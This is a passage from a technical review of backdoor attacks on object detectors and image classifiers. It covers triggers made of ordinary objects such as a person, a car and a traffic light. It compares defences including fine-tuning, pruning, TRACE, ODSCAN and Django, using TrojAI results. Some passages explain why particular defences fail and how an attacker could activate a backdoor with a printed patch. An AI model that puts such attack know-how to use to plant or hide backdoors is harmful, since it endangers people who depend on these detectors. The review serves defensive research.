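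Fine-tuning trains the model a little further, here on correctly labelled pictures, in the hope that it unlearns the backdoor. Chen and colleagues trained for five epochs on 5,000 pictures from COCO's clean validation set. They froze the backbone, the large part of the network that extracts visual features. The attack success rate fell only from about 89% to 65%.

They suspect that too few of the pictures contained the trigger. If it was as common as in the training set (1.5%), only about 75 of the 5,000 pictures showed a person and a car with a correctly labelled traffic light. The original training set had about 1,200 such pictures with a false label.

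Fine-tuning can fail against patches for a different reason. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) observed that the neurons that recognise a patch are often inactive on clean pictures, so further training leaves their weights unchanged. For a traffic-sign backdoor in Faster R-CNN, fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate only from 99% to 92%. Neurons that respond to people and cars are routinely active on clean pictures, so fine-tuning can change them, but so few pictures contradict the false rule that there is little error to correct.

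The 65% therefore applies only to one rather limited version of the defence. A defender could retrain the whole network or collect more street scenes. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. The defence that Lee and colleagues later designed for clean-image backdoors is similar, but it first resets some of the weights.

### Pruning made the attack stronger

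Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean pictures, on the assumption that the backdoor uses neurons the model doesn't otherwise need. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed neurons from the last convolutional layer until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by about 4%. Against patch-like triggers, this cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition model, where the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and from 98% to 35% in the Faster R-CNN sign detector.

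When Chen and colleagues pruned their classifier, the mAP gradually fell and the attack success rate rose. They speculate that pruning removed neurons that had been suppressing the backdoor. These neurons may have learned to detect the traffic light from correctly labelled pictures that contained only part of the trigger.

A simpler explanation for the rise in success rate is that pruning made the model worse at recognising traffic lights. The attack counts as successful whenever the model fails to report the traffic light, so any such damage raises the success rate. Pruning a clean model by the same amount would have shown how much of the rise had nothing to do with the backdoor. Testing an appearing attack would also have helped, because damage from pruning isn't particularly likely to make a model report trucks that aren't there.

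Chen and colleagues also did not test pruning followed by fine-tuning, the combination that Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg recommend. The combination reduced the success rate of the sign backdoor to 29%. It would probably be less effective against a co-occurrence trigger, because a defender would prune the neurons for people and cars among the last.

### Distorting the input

In *DeepSweep*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume that a backdoor needs a fairly exact trigger, and that distorting the picture will break it. They tried 71 image transformations and kept six. The defender first fine-tunes the model on transformed clean pictures, so that it can cope with the distortion, and then transforms every incoming picture. This worked against eight attacks, all of which used added patterns. Qiu and colleagues explicitly excluded triggers made of a picture's own content, such as green cars. Tianwei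 Zhang, who co-wrote *DeepSweep*, also co-wrote the clean-image attack.

Chen and colleagues this time fine-tuned the whole model on 10,000 clean pictures altered with six transformations. With more epochs, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 38%, but the mAP also fell, from 90% to 70%. The trigger consists of ordinary objects such as cars, so distorting them enough to block the backdoor also makes them hard to classify. They conclude that the transformations change the picture too much for the model to recognise ordinary objects properly.

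A 20-point loss makes the defence useless in practice, but the test is also the strongest evidence that the backdoor can be weakened. The model's poorer recognition should have made it miss more traffic lights, yet it missed far fewer in the triggered scenes. The improvement may have come from the fine-tuning alone, which used twice as many clean pictures as the earlier test and could change the whole network. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pictures without distorting them would have separated the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the distortion.

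### Four causes, and what changes in a detector

All of these tests used multi-label classifiers. The reasons for the failures suggest which of them to expect in object detectors:

| Reason for the failure | Defences | Expected in an object detector |
|---|---|---|
| The attack adds no foreign pixels | Trigger synthesis | Depends on whether a small pattern can have the same effect |
| The trigger survives an overlay | STRIP | Similar failure |
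| The trigger shares its features with ordinary classes | Grad-CAM, activation clustering, pruning, input preprocessing | Similar for pruning and preprocessing, less certain for clustering |
| Clean data seldom contains the combination | Fine-tuning | The same shortage of examples |

Activation clustering might work better in an object detector, where a defender can compare single boxes instead of whole scenes, but nobody has tested this on co-occurrence backdoors. If the attacker relabels a car as a truck, the features in that box are still largely those of a car. A truck box drawn on an empty stretch of road should look even less like a truck. A disappearing attack would still go undetected, because a hidden traffic light has no box to compare.

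*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts STRIP by averaging the entropy over all the boxes in a picture, and tests it on detectors with a co-occurrence backdoor. It reports an AUROC of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a defence ranks a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one.

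### TRACE: changing the background and moving a stop sign

The same paper introduces TRACE, a defence for detectors that someone else has trained. It combines two tests and needs only the detector's output and some public pictures.

The first test changes the background. TRACE blends the incoming picture with about 30 other scenes, each at low opacity, and records how much the confidence of each detected object varies. The detector's confidence in an ordinary object depends partly on the surroundings, so it varies. A patch that the detector labels as a person keeps almost the same confidence against every background, with a variance of 0.008 in one example. Some ordinary objects, such as stop signs, are just as steady, so TRACE ignores objects that closely resemble a reference picture of their class and takes the lowest variance among the rest.

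A patch that hides objects produces no box, so the background test cannot find it. The second test therefore relies on how steadily the detector recognises stop signs. TRACE pastes small stop signs at random positions, in about 50 rounds, and records the detector's confidence in them. The confidence drops sharply near a hiding patch. When a stop sign covers the patch, the detector recognises the sign again, and objects that the patch had hidden may reappear. TRACE measures the changes in confidence and any new boxes, and computes how much the result varies with position.

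The final score is

σ(variation with the stop sign's position) − σ(variation with the background)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With invented values of 0.2 and 0.008, the score is 0.550 − 0.502 = 0.048. For a clean picture with values of 0.02 and 0.06, it is 0.505 − 0.515 = −0.010. The defender flags pictures above a threshold, which can be set to zero if there is nothing better to go on.

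Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on seven attacks, including the disappearing version of Chen and colleagues' label-only attack. According to their supplementary material (2025), they made sure every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Ma and colleagues had reached only 14% with Faster R-CNN by deleting the boxes of people in blue T-shirts, so a rate above 90% is notable for that model. Zhang and colleagues do not give the poisoning rate or list the objects that formed the trigger, though their illustration shows a person and an umbrella.

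The table gives AUROC values. The second column averages TRACE's results for the other six attacks, and the remaining columns cover the co-occurrence backdoor. TeCo checks how predictions change under blur, noise and other common corruptions, and SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values. Detector Cleanse is the overlay check that Zhao and colleagues also tried.

| Detector and collection | TRACE, other attacks | TRACE | TeCo | Detector Cleanse | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
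|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| YOLOv5, synthetic traffic signs | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

TRACE was the best of the five against the co-occurrence backdoor, but it did clearly worse than against the other attacks. According to the supplementary material, this significant drop occurred because natural features served as both ordinary content and trigger. SCALE-UP scored well below 0.5 because it flags pictures that are more consistent than clean ones, and the triggered pictures were less consistent.

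It is less clear why TRACE works at all here, because Zhang and colleagues did not test its two parts separately on this attack. The background test probably contributes little, since a person and an umbrella are ordinary objects and the detector's confidence in them should vary as it does for any others. The stop signs are more likely to help. If one covers the umbrella, it breaks the combination, and the hidden person can reappear as a new box. If this explanation is right, TRACE should do worse in a busy street, where a small stop sign can cover one pedestrian but leaves ten others to complete the trigger.

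TRACE is also too inaccurate for a car's camera. On COCO with YOLOv5, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.80 for this attack. Suppose this means that it catches 80% of triggered pictures and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. If 1.5% of pictures contain the trigger, only about one alarm in 17 would be correct. TRACE would also have to run the detector about 80 extra times for every picture.

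## How the ODSCAN scanner reconstructs a trigger from a trained detector

TRACE has to run on every picture a detector receives, whereas a scanner examines the model once, before anyone uses it. Cheng and colleagues built ODSCAN (2024), a scanner for object detectors. Using the model's weights and about 20 clean pictures per class, the defender searches for a patch that could be the trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does for classifiers. Cheng and colleagues allow that the attacker may have controlled the whole training process, but they assume that the trigger is a small patch, placed in the background or on an object without covering it completely.

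### Why detectors are harder to search

Trigger inversion improves a patch in many small steps. Each step follows the slope of the model's output, so a small change in the patch has to produce a small change in the output. But if the low-confidence filter drops boxes below 0.05, raising a box's confidence from 0.03 to 0.04 doesn't change the detector's final list of boxes. ODSCAN therefore works with the candidate boxes before the filter and non-maximum suppression, where every confidence varies smoothly.

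The number of possibilities is also enormous. A picture of 300×300 pixels contains (300 × 299 / 2)², or about 2 billion, different rectangles. The defender knows neither where the trigger belongs nor where the false box will appear, and for each pair of places the target could be any of, say, 80 classes. That gives about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. Cheng and colleagues reduce them with three observations:

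- A trigger usually has to be near the object it affects. In one test model, a patch on a traffic sign changed the sign's class, but the same patch farther away did not. The scanner only needs to try places on and around the objects in the picture.
- The detector's own candidate boxes cover the picture well. For most of 100 random rectangles, one of SSD's 8,732 boxes overlapped the rectangle by more than 0.5.
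- The defender doesn't have to guess which box the attack affects. A patch that pushes all boxes towards the target class soon raises some of them more than others.

Some triggers work only in a precise form. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, which describes a set of test models built by the US standards institute, gives the example of a backdoor that a red square activates but a red triangle does not. Other triggers need the right colour, texture or position. One of the test models had a grey triangle as its trigger. Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the correct position, size and target class, but the pattern it produced still had a very low attack success rate.

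Clean detectors have weaknesses that nobody planted. In one clean model, a patch made the detector mistake one traffic sign for another 60% of the time. The two signs looked alike, and the patch covered part of what distinguished them. Cheng and colleagues report that many such patches succeed more than half the time, so a high success rate alone doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

### Background as a class

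A detector labels most of its candidate boxes "background" and leaves them out of its final list. If background counts as a class like any other, every effect becomes a change from a victim class to a target class:

| Effect in a street scene | Change of class |
|---|---|
| A car comes out as a truck | Car → truck |
| A traffic light disappears | Traffic light → background |
| A truck appears on an empty road | Background → truck |
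| The box of a traffic light moves | Traffic light → background in the old place, background → traffic light in the new one |

The last row describes an effect that the earlier definitions did not include. The box only seems to move, because one candidate box drops out of the list and another enters it.

Cheng and colleagues combine all of these in two conditions. As before, b is the true box of the victim object and D(x) is the detector's final list for a triggered picture:

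(b, victim class) is not in D(x)

(F(b, t), target class) is in D(x)

Here t is the trigger's box, and F gives the location of the false detection. For a misclassification, F(b, t) is b. If the detector reports the patch as an object, F(b, t) is t. For a moved box, F(b, t) is b shifted by a fixed distance, and the victim and target classes are the same. The scanner does not need to determine F, because it searches for a change of class among existing boxes.

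### Random patches and a shortlist of five

With 80 classes plus background, there are 81 × 80 = 6,480 possible pairs of victim and target, and a full search for each would take far too long. ODSCAN first makes a shortlist:

1. Take the clean pictures that contain one possible victim class.
2. Stamp random patches on or near those objects.
3. Collect the candidate boxes that overlap the objects by at least 0.5, and average the probabilities that the detector assigns to every other class.
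4. Repeat this for all victim classes, and keep the five pairs with the highest averages.

ODSCAN does not rely on its random patches to activate the backdoor, because the target class's probability is often raised even without the right patch. This happens because the detector learns during poisoned training that only a small patch separates the victim class from the target class. In a model poisoned to label horses as bears, the boxes around horses had the highest average probability for "horse" and the next highest for "bear".

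An appearing attack gives a much weaker signal. In one such model, the target class ranked second after "background", but its average probability was tiny because most background boxes were unrelated to the attack. Its rank was still high enough to put the right pair on the shortlist.

Cheng and colleagues checked the shortlist on 36 backdoored models. A shortlist of two pairs included the correct pair for 28 models, and a shortlist of five included it for 35. Extending the shortlist to ten made no difference. In another model, where the detector reported the patch itself as an object, 30 random patches per class failed to reveal the target. When 500 patches were tried, one resembled the trigger closely enough to reveal the target, but trying that many takes longer.

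### From all the boxes to a few

For each pair on the shortlist, ODSCAN starts with a warm-up, which looks for a patch that minimises

L₁ = Σ Bᵢ · ℓ(pᵢ, target)

The sum runs over the candidate boxes. The term pᵢ is the class probabilities of box i, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the target's probability. Bᵢ is 1 for boxes that should change class and −1 for the others, so the search also avoids changing those. If the victim is a real object, Bᵢ is 1 for boxes that overlap it by at least 0.5. If the victim is background, Bᵢ is 1 for boxes that overlap the object by less than 0.5.

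The warm-up alone is rarely enough, because the attack affects only a few of the boxes. The next stage therefore weights each box by cᵢ, its current confidence in the target class:

L₂ = Σ Bᵢ · cᵢ · ℓ(pᵢ, target)

Suppose 1,000 background boxes count towards the sum. The patch has raised two of them to a confidence of 0.05, and the other 998 are at 0.000001. The loss ℓ is 3.0 for each of the two boxes and 13.8 for each of the others, so the two contribute less than 0.1% of the warm-up sum. When each loss is weighted by its box's confidence, the two boxes contribute 2 × 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.30 and the other 998 contribute a total of 0.014, so the two make up about 96% of the weighted sum.

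The search has to treat the weight as a constant within each step. Otherwise it could reduce the sum by pushing the two confidences to zero, which is the opposite of what the defender wants.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate both stages on model 51, an SSD detector with an appearing backdoor. On a clean picture, the background boxes they plotted all had very low confidence in the target class. The real trigger raised the confidence of a few boxes far above the rest. After 20 rounds of warm-up, the reconstructed patch had raised the confidence of some boxes slightly, but not enough for any to enter the final list, and the loss had barely fallen. Over ten more rounds with the weights applied, the loss dropped quickly and the promising boxes passed the threshold.

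This shows that the weighting works, but Cheng and colleagues had supplied the trigger's true position and shape. A defender doesn't have this information.

### A mask with straight edges

Neural Cleanse can set a separate mask value for every pixel, which often produces scattered dots instead of a solid shape. ODSCAN restricts the patch to a polygon inside a small square. It still stamps the patch with Neural Cleanse's formula, but it multiplies the ordinary mask m by a polygon mask m_θ and sets the result to zero outside the square. The polygon is defined by eight numbers, two for each corner of the square, which set where a straight line cuts off that corner.

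For the corner at (0, 0), the line runs from (x₁, 0) to (0, y₁). A point (i, j) lies beyond the line, and so inside the polygon, if

v = y₁·i + x₁·j − x₁·y₁

is positive. A mask that jumped from 0 to 1 at the line would have no slope for the search to follow. ODSCAN replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

H(v) = tanh(γ·v)/2 + 0.5

The number γ sets how steep the curve is. At γ = 10, values of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.02, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.98.

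Suppose the line cuts both sides 4 pixels from the corner. At the point (1, 1), v = 4 + 4 − 16 = −8, so the mask value is nearly 0. The point (2, 2) lies on the line and gets 0.5, while at (5, 5), v = 24 and the value is nearly 1. The mask m_θ is the product of the values for all four corners. A line along the square's diagonal leaves a triangle, and other settings leave rectangles or trapezoids.

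With this mask, ODSCAN recovered a patch very close to the grey triangle that Neural Cleanse had missed. The patch worked on all the validation pictures.

### The final decision

ODSCAN classifies a detector as backdoored if one of the reconstructed patches meets two conditions:

ASR ≥ 0.6 and confidence in the target class ≥ 0.8

Cheng and colleagues chose these thresholds using models known to be clean or backdoored. The reconstructed patches had an average ASR of 0.42 on clean models and 0.85 on backdoored ones. Some patches on clean models reached 0.6 to 0.7, but rarely with high confidence. Confidence averaged 0.8 for five patches from clean models and above 0.95 for five from backdoored ones. Since 0.8 is also the confidence threshold, many patches from clean models would pass a test based on confidence alone.

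Model 51 failed this final test. In their supplement, Cheng and colleagues list it among ODSCAN's failures and say its backdoor moves a box. The two descriptions are compatible, because a box that newly appears counts as moved. The trigger had to cover the whole traffic sign to work reliably. When it covered only part of the sign, the attack worked just 50% of the time. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a trigger isn't legitimate, because it hides the object it is supposed to affect.

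### Results in the TrojAI competition

TrojAI was a research programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted scanners to a server, which ran them on models that the teams had never seen. Two of the rounds covered object detectors:

| | Round 10 (2022) | Round 13 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | COCO | Artificial traffic signs in street scenes, aerial photographs |
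| Detectors | Two designs | SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR |
| Effects | Misclassification, disappearing | The same, plus appearing and moved boxes |
| ROC-AUC of ODSCAN | 0.951 (second place) | 0.926 (first place) |
| ROC-AUC of the best other entry | 0.963 | 0.763 |

ROC-AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for TRACE, but here it compares whole models instead of pictures.

According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the winner of round 10 was a customised version of ODSCAN from Cheng and colleagues' own research group. The strongest entries in both rounds therefore used the same basic method. Cheng and colleagues had suspected instead that the round 10 winner relied partly on a classifier trained on the weights of many example models.

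Cheng and colleagues also tested ODSCAN on 265 models from the two rounds. It found 123 of 129 backdoored detectors and wrongly flagged 8 of 136 clean ones, an accuracy of 95%. Four scanners adapted from image classification, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified only 56 to 62% of the models correctly, even with the best threshold chosen for each. The model counts match those of the competition's released training sets, which Cheng and colleagues also used to set ODSCAN's thresholds, so the results on the server's hidden models are better evidence.

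ODSCAN's success varied little between backdoor effects. It found 50 of the 52 backdoors that caused misclassification, 44 of the 47 that made objects disappear, all 15 that moved a bounding box, and 14 of the 16 that made the detector report the patch as an object.

The difference in speed was much larger. ODSCAN took about 7 minutes per scan on average, compared with about 50 hours for Neural Cleanse, which tried every pair of classes. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, Neural Cleanse took 167 hours per model. ABS took about 8 minutes because it also narrows the search first. NIST allowed 10 minutes per model in round 13, which ruled out an exhaustive search.

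The code Cheng and colleagues released is a smaller demonstration that uses five pictures and three candidate classes by default. It has separate programs for misclassification and appearing attacks.

### What each part contributes

Cheng and colleagues removed one part of ODSCAN at a time and scanned 12 backdoored and 12 clean detectors, all trained on the artificial traffic signs:

| Version | Backdoors found (of 12) | False alarms (of 12) | Seconds per model |
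|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11 | 1 | 449 |
| No shortlist of pairs | 11 | 2 | 8,565 |
| Square instead of polygon | 6 | 1 | 463 |
| No weighting of boxes | 9 | 1 | 510 |
| No confidence threshold | 12 | 4 | 444 |

With so few models, a difference of one or two could be chance, but the polygon mask clearly matters, since ODSCAN missed half the backdoors without it. The shortlist mostly saves time, reducing a scan from more than two hours to under eight minutes. The confidence threshold prevented three false alarms but made ODSCAN miss one backdoor.

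The length of the warm-up made less difference. ODSCAN found ten backdoors without it, 11 with 10 or 20 rounds, and nine with 30.

The size of the search area mattered as much as the polygon. With a square 6% as wide as the picture, ODSCAN found 11 of the 12 backdoors. At 3% it found nine, at 12% five, and at 25% three. The attackers' patches were usually 5 to 10% as wide as the picture, so a 6% square was a good match. A defender who doesn't know the approximate size of the trigger could miss most of the backdoors.

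### Other attacks on the scanner

ODSCAN also detected some attacks from outside the competition. One of the BadDet attacks uses a single patch to change the class of every object in the picture. ODSCAN flagged 29 of 30 detectors with this backdoor and none of 30 clean ones. In another test, on street photographs from the self-driving research dataset KITTI, a patch made backdoored SSD detectors classify pedestrians as cars. ODSCAN classified 19 of the 20 models in this test correctly, where 10 were backdoored and 10 were clean.

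ODSCAN found all 30 detectors in which one trigger had two or more effects, such as making one object disappear and another appear. It needs to reconstruct only one of the effects to find the backdoor.

A trigger spread over the whole picture defeated ODSCAN. The reconstructed patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 10%, although the shortlist had included the right pair. When Cheng and colleagues removed the polygon mask, the search found a pattern with an ASR of 100%. The mask, which helps with triangles, therefore hinders the search when the trigger isn't a compact shape. Cheng and colleagues consider whole-picture triggers impractical for real attacks, since an attacker can stick a patch on an object but can't easily change an entire scene.

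Cheng and colleagues also trained detectors to report the false class with a confidence of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.51. ODSCAN reconstructed patches that always worked, with confidences of 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50. They conclude that the scanner is robust against this attack, because the confidence on a clean model was 0.002. But the confidences for all three backdoored detectors are below the scanner's threshold of 0.8, so its normal rule would classify them as clean. Lowering the threshold would catch these detectors but probably also let in more natural patches.

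### Django: weights that fall again

Much of the same group developed another scanner for detectors, *Django* (2023), which Zhao and colleagues argued must fail against their umbrella trigger. In the *Django* paper, Shen, Cheng and colleagues examined why an ordinary search fails. In one backdoored detector, 84 candidate boxes lay close to the victim object, but the real trigger substantially raised the target class's score in only about ten and hardly changed the others. A search that averages over all 84 therefore mostly follows boxes that the backdoor barely affects.

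The loss can be misleadingly high or low. In one detector with a misclassification backdoor, it stayed above 10 throughout the search. In another with a disappearing backdoor, it fell below 0.1 while the attack success rate (ASR) remained at zero. Most boxes near an object already count as background, so the average loss can be low even if the one box that matters is still classified as the object.

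Django gives each box k the loss

−IoU(bₖ, b) · φ(pₖ^γ; μₖ, σₖ) · log pₖ

Here pₖ is the box's confidence in the target class, and IoU measures its overlap with the object's true box b. The exponent γ adjusts the confidence before weighting, and φ is a normal distribution with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. The search starts with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, so all boxes initially get similar weights. It later narrows the curve and moves its peak to higher confidences.

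Suppose the mean has reached 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.2, with γ = 1. A box with confidence 0.01 then gets a weight of 0.30, one with 0.4 gets 1.99, and one with 0.9 gets 0.09. This concentrates the search on boxes that are close to changing class and gives little weight to those that have already changed. ODSCAN's weight, by contrast, keeps rising with the confidence.

Django also makes a shortlist, but it runs the detector on clean pictures instead of adding random patches. It keeps a pair if the possible target is among the top five classes for at least half of the boxes around the victim. For COCO, this reduced the pairs from 6,320 to about 93, compared with ODSCAN's five.

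Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models from the same two TrojAI rounds, covering only misclassification and disappearing backdoors. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.875 to 1.00 across six combinations of detector and image dataset. Scanning Faster R-CNN on the artificial traffic signs took about 35 minutes, while ODSCAN took 13 in its own tests, though the hardware may have differed. Without Django's weighting, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.75 for SSD and from 0.875 to 0.75 for the other two designs. Each of these figures comes from only eight models.

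Django detected low-confidence backdoors at 0.8 and 0.6 but failed at 0.51. However, the backdoor at 0.51 worked only 4% of the time if the user of the detector ignored all boxes with a confidence below 0.8.

### Conclusions of the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds, which also covered language models and other kinds of AI. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, is fast and needs no pictures, but it works less well on large models. Cheng and colleagues report that the best result from weight analysis on the round 13 detectors was a ROC-AUC of 0.694.

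False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these much like a planted backdoor. The organisers tried to build accurate models that resisted natural patches, to make these shortcuts easier to distinguish from planted backdoors. A detector downloaded from the internet may not have been trained as carefully, so a scanner could raise more false alarms on it than it did in the competition.

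Scanners also tended to overfit to the round their developers had tuned them for. Many worked well across different network designs but were sensitive to changes in training settings or the trigger. ODSCAN's results with different search areas are an example.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. In small tests, Cheng and colleagues stamped the reconstructed patches on clean pictures, kept the correct annotations and trained the detectors further. This reduced the attack success rate to almost zero for three kinds of attack, while ordinary fine-tuning worked for only one. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. They recommend combining scanners with checks on where data and models come from, filters on incoming data, and monitoring during use.

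They also warn that trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and can work poorly when the trigger looks like ordinary data. A pedestrian or car in a street scene is ordinary data, unlike the triggers in the two object-detection rounds, which were artificial patterns added to the pictures.

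## ODSCAN tested on detectors with co-occurrence backdoors

Almost all of ODSCAN's tests used stamped patches, but Cheng and colleagues also ran it on detectors whose trigger was a pair of ordinary objects. They based these backdoors on attacks by Lin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, and did not alter any training images.

An example of the attack uses a street scene with a pedestrian, a car, a traffic light and a sign, where the light and the sign together form the trigger. One backdoored detector labels the traffic light as a bus. Another detects all four objects correctly but also detects a nonexistent bus in the background.

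The experiment itself used simpler pictures. These were TrojAI's street scenes with artificial traffic signs, so both trigger objects were signs. For each backdoored detector, Cheng and colleagues picked two of the objects at random. They tested two effects on two detector designs, with ten backdoored and ten clean detectors for each combination:

| Effect | Detector | mAP, clean models | mAP, backdoored models | ASR | Backdoors found | False alarms |
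|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | SSD | 0.849 | 0.847 | 93.8% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 0.967 | 0.966 | 99.1% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Appearing | SSD | 0.849 | 0.854 | 90.5% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Appearing | Faster R-CNN | 0.967 | 0.967 | 99.7% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

ODSCAN found 39 of the 40 backdoors and raised no false alarms. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why it missed the other one, or give the poisoning rate or the distance between the two signs.

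The last column may count some clean detectors twice. Cheng and colleagues refer to their BadDet test for the clean models' accuracy. This suggests that they used the same ten SSD and ten Faster R-CNN detectors in both tests and for both effects. If so, there were 20 clean detectors, not 40.

### How much 40 detectors can show

A scanner that misses a quarter of all such backdoors would still find ten out of ten in about 6% of tests, because 0.75¹⁰ = 0.056. The table below gives the highest true error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still occur 5% of the time:

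| Result | Observed error rate | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 backdoors found | 0% | 26% |
| 9 of 10 backdoors found | 10% | 39% |
| 39 of 40 backdoors found | 2.5% | 11% |
| No false alarms on 20 clean detectors | 0% | 14% |
| No false alarms on 40 clean detectors | 0% | 7% |

The figure for all 40 backdoors assumes that ODSCAN is equally good at all four combinations. These limits account only for chance, not for how results might differ with other kinds of pictures or with detectors that somebody else trained.

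The competition models give some idea of how much that matters. ODSCAN wrongly flagged 5 of the 32 clean SSD and Faster R-CNN detectors from TrojAI for the same kind of artificial scenes. At that error rate, all 20 clean detectors in the co-occurrence test would pass only about 3% of the time. Those 20 were probably easier to classify, perhaps because one group had trained them all in a similar way. This is weak evidence, though, because 5 out of 32 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate.

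### Why a search for a patch can find a pair of objects

Chen and colleagues argued that their attack leaves nothing for trigger inversion to recover. Cheng and colleagues reply that one of the two objects acts as the trigger for an attack on the other.

Call the two signs A and B, and suppose that the backdoor turns B into a bus. Let a be 1 if the picture contains A and 0 if it doesn't, and define b in the same way for B. The backdoor acts when

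a · b = 1

ODSCAN checks one victim class at a time, using pictures that contain it. When the victim is B, b is 1 in every picture, so the condition reduces to a = 1, as with an ordinary patch trigger. Any patch that the detector takes for sign A will make it label B as a bus. Cheng and colleagues report that the recovered patches closely resemble A, although their paper doesn't include an image of one.

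Chen and colleagues were right that the training pictures contain no added pattern, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because the search requires only that the detector respond to the appearance of sign A. This rebuts their conclusion only for object detectors, since Cheng and colleagues did not scan any multi-label classifiers.

Another test by Cheng and colleagues supports the explanation. They trained SSD detectors with a picture of a traffic sign as an ordinary stamped trigger. ODSCAN reconstructed a similar patch that worked every time, with a confidence of 0.88. For a red triangle, a hollow circle and a random polygon, the confidence was 0.84 or 0.85. The search can therefore reproduce a sign at least as well as a simple shape, although in this test they gave it the target class.

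The same reasoning may explain why Neural Cleanse missed the composite backdoors of Lin and colleagues. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that makes the model assign pictures of every class to the target class. If the backdoored model labels an aeroplane and a car together as "bird", a patch that resembles a car should work only on pictures of aeroplanes, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. Searching each victim class separately avoids this problem.

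ODSCAN's detection of all 20 appearing backdoors is harder to explain. The victim in these attacks is the background, which every picture has, so choosing pictures by victim class doesn't guarantee that they contain B. If only a third of the pictures contained B, a patch resembling A would work on about 33% of them, well below ODSCAN's 60% threshold. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss this, but the search may have used groups of pictures that all showed the same sign, or the patches may have combined features of both signs.

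A co-occurrence trigger may even make it easier for ODSCAN to shortlist the right pair of classes. Some of the defender's clean pictures of B probably also show A, and in those the detector already reports a bus. This raises the average probability of "bus" for B before the search has found anything. A stamped trigger doesn't have this effect, because clean pictures never contain it. This is an inference from how ODSCAN works, and nobody has checked it.

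The result also weakens the objection in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* that an attacker cannot add a co-occurrence trigger to a picture at will. If a small patch resembling sign A is enough to activate the backdoor, the attacker can print one and stick it next to sign B.

### From two signs to a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light

With three trigger objects, the condition becomes a · b · c = 1. Choosing pictures with a traffic light sets one factor to 1 and leaves two. Suppose eight of the defender's 20 traffic-light pictures also show a car. A patch that resembles a pedestrian can complete the trigger only in those eight, so its success rate is at most 40% and ODSCAN classifies the detector as clean. For ODSCAN to detect the backdoor, at least 12 of the 20 pictures would have to show a car.

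Many photographs of traffic lights also show cars, so ODSCAN might still find this trigger. For rarer combinations, the defender could choose pictures by pairs of classes, but COCO has thousands of pairs. The search could also try to draw both missing objects in one patch, which would be difficult in a small square.

Traffic signs are also unusually easy to reconstruct. All signs of one class have the same shape and colours, so one small picture can represent the whole class. Zhang and colleagues call them "natural backdoor objects" because detectors recognise them almost as consistently as they recognise a planted trigger.

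People and cars vary much more, which could help or hinder the search. A detector that recognises people in all kinds of clothes may classify many different patches as a person, so the search has more possible solutions. But the patch has to fit into a square about 6% as wide as the picture. In a picture 300 pixels wide, the square is 18 pixels wide and covers 0.36% of the area. A distant pedestrian would fit, but a nearby car would not, unless a detail such as a wheel were enough to set off the backdoor.

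ODSCAN missed most of the patch backdoors when Cheng and colleagues doubled the square's width, so enlarging the square isn't a simple solution. The planted patches in that test were small, though, so a larger square might do better when the trigger is a large object.

ODSCAN also assumes that the trigger works close to its victim, but the pedestrian may be on the other side of the road. In the TrojAI detectors that Cheng and colleagues examined, triggers that worked from a distance also worked close up. If the same holds for objects, a patch next to the traffic light could have the same effect as the distant pedestrian. A backdoor that requires a particular arrangement, such as an umbrella above a person's head, could be harder to find because the patch would also have to be in the right position.

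The experiment included no disappearing attacks, although the ODSCAN paper's introduction mentions that two objects together could hide a third. ODSCAN therefore remains untested against Chen and colleagues' main attack, which hides the traffic light. It did find most disappearing backdoors with patch triggers, which is encouraging.

One difficulty could be that label changes alone plant a weaker disappearing backdoor in some detectors, as Ma and colleagues found with Faster R-CNN. Changing a box's class or adding a false box gives the detector a direct example of the wrong answer, which may be why the Faster R-CNN backdoors in Cheng and colleagues' experiment worked more than 99% of the time. If a disappearing backdoor is less reliable, the reconstructed patch is less likely to reach the 60% threshold.

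### Later tests of ODSCAN

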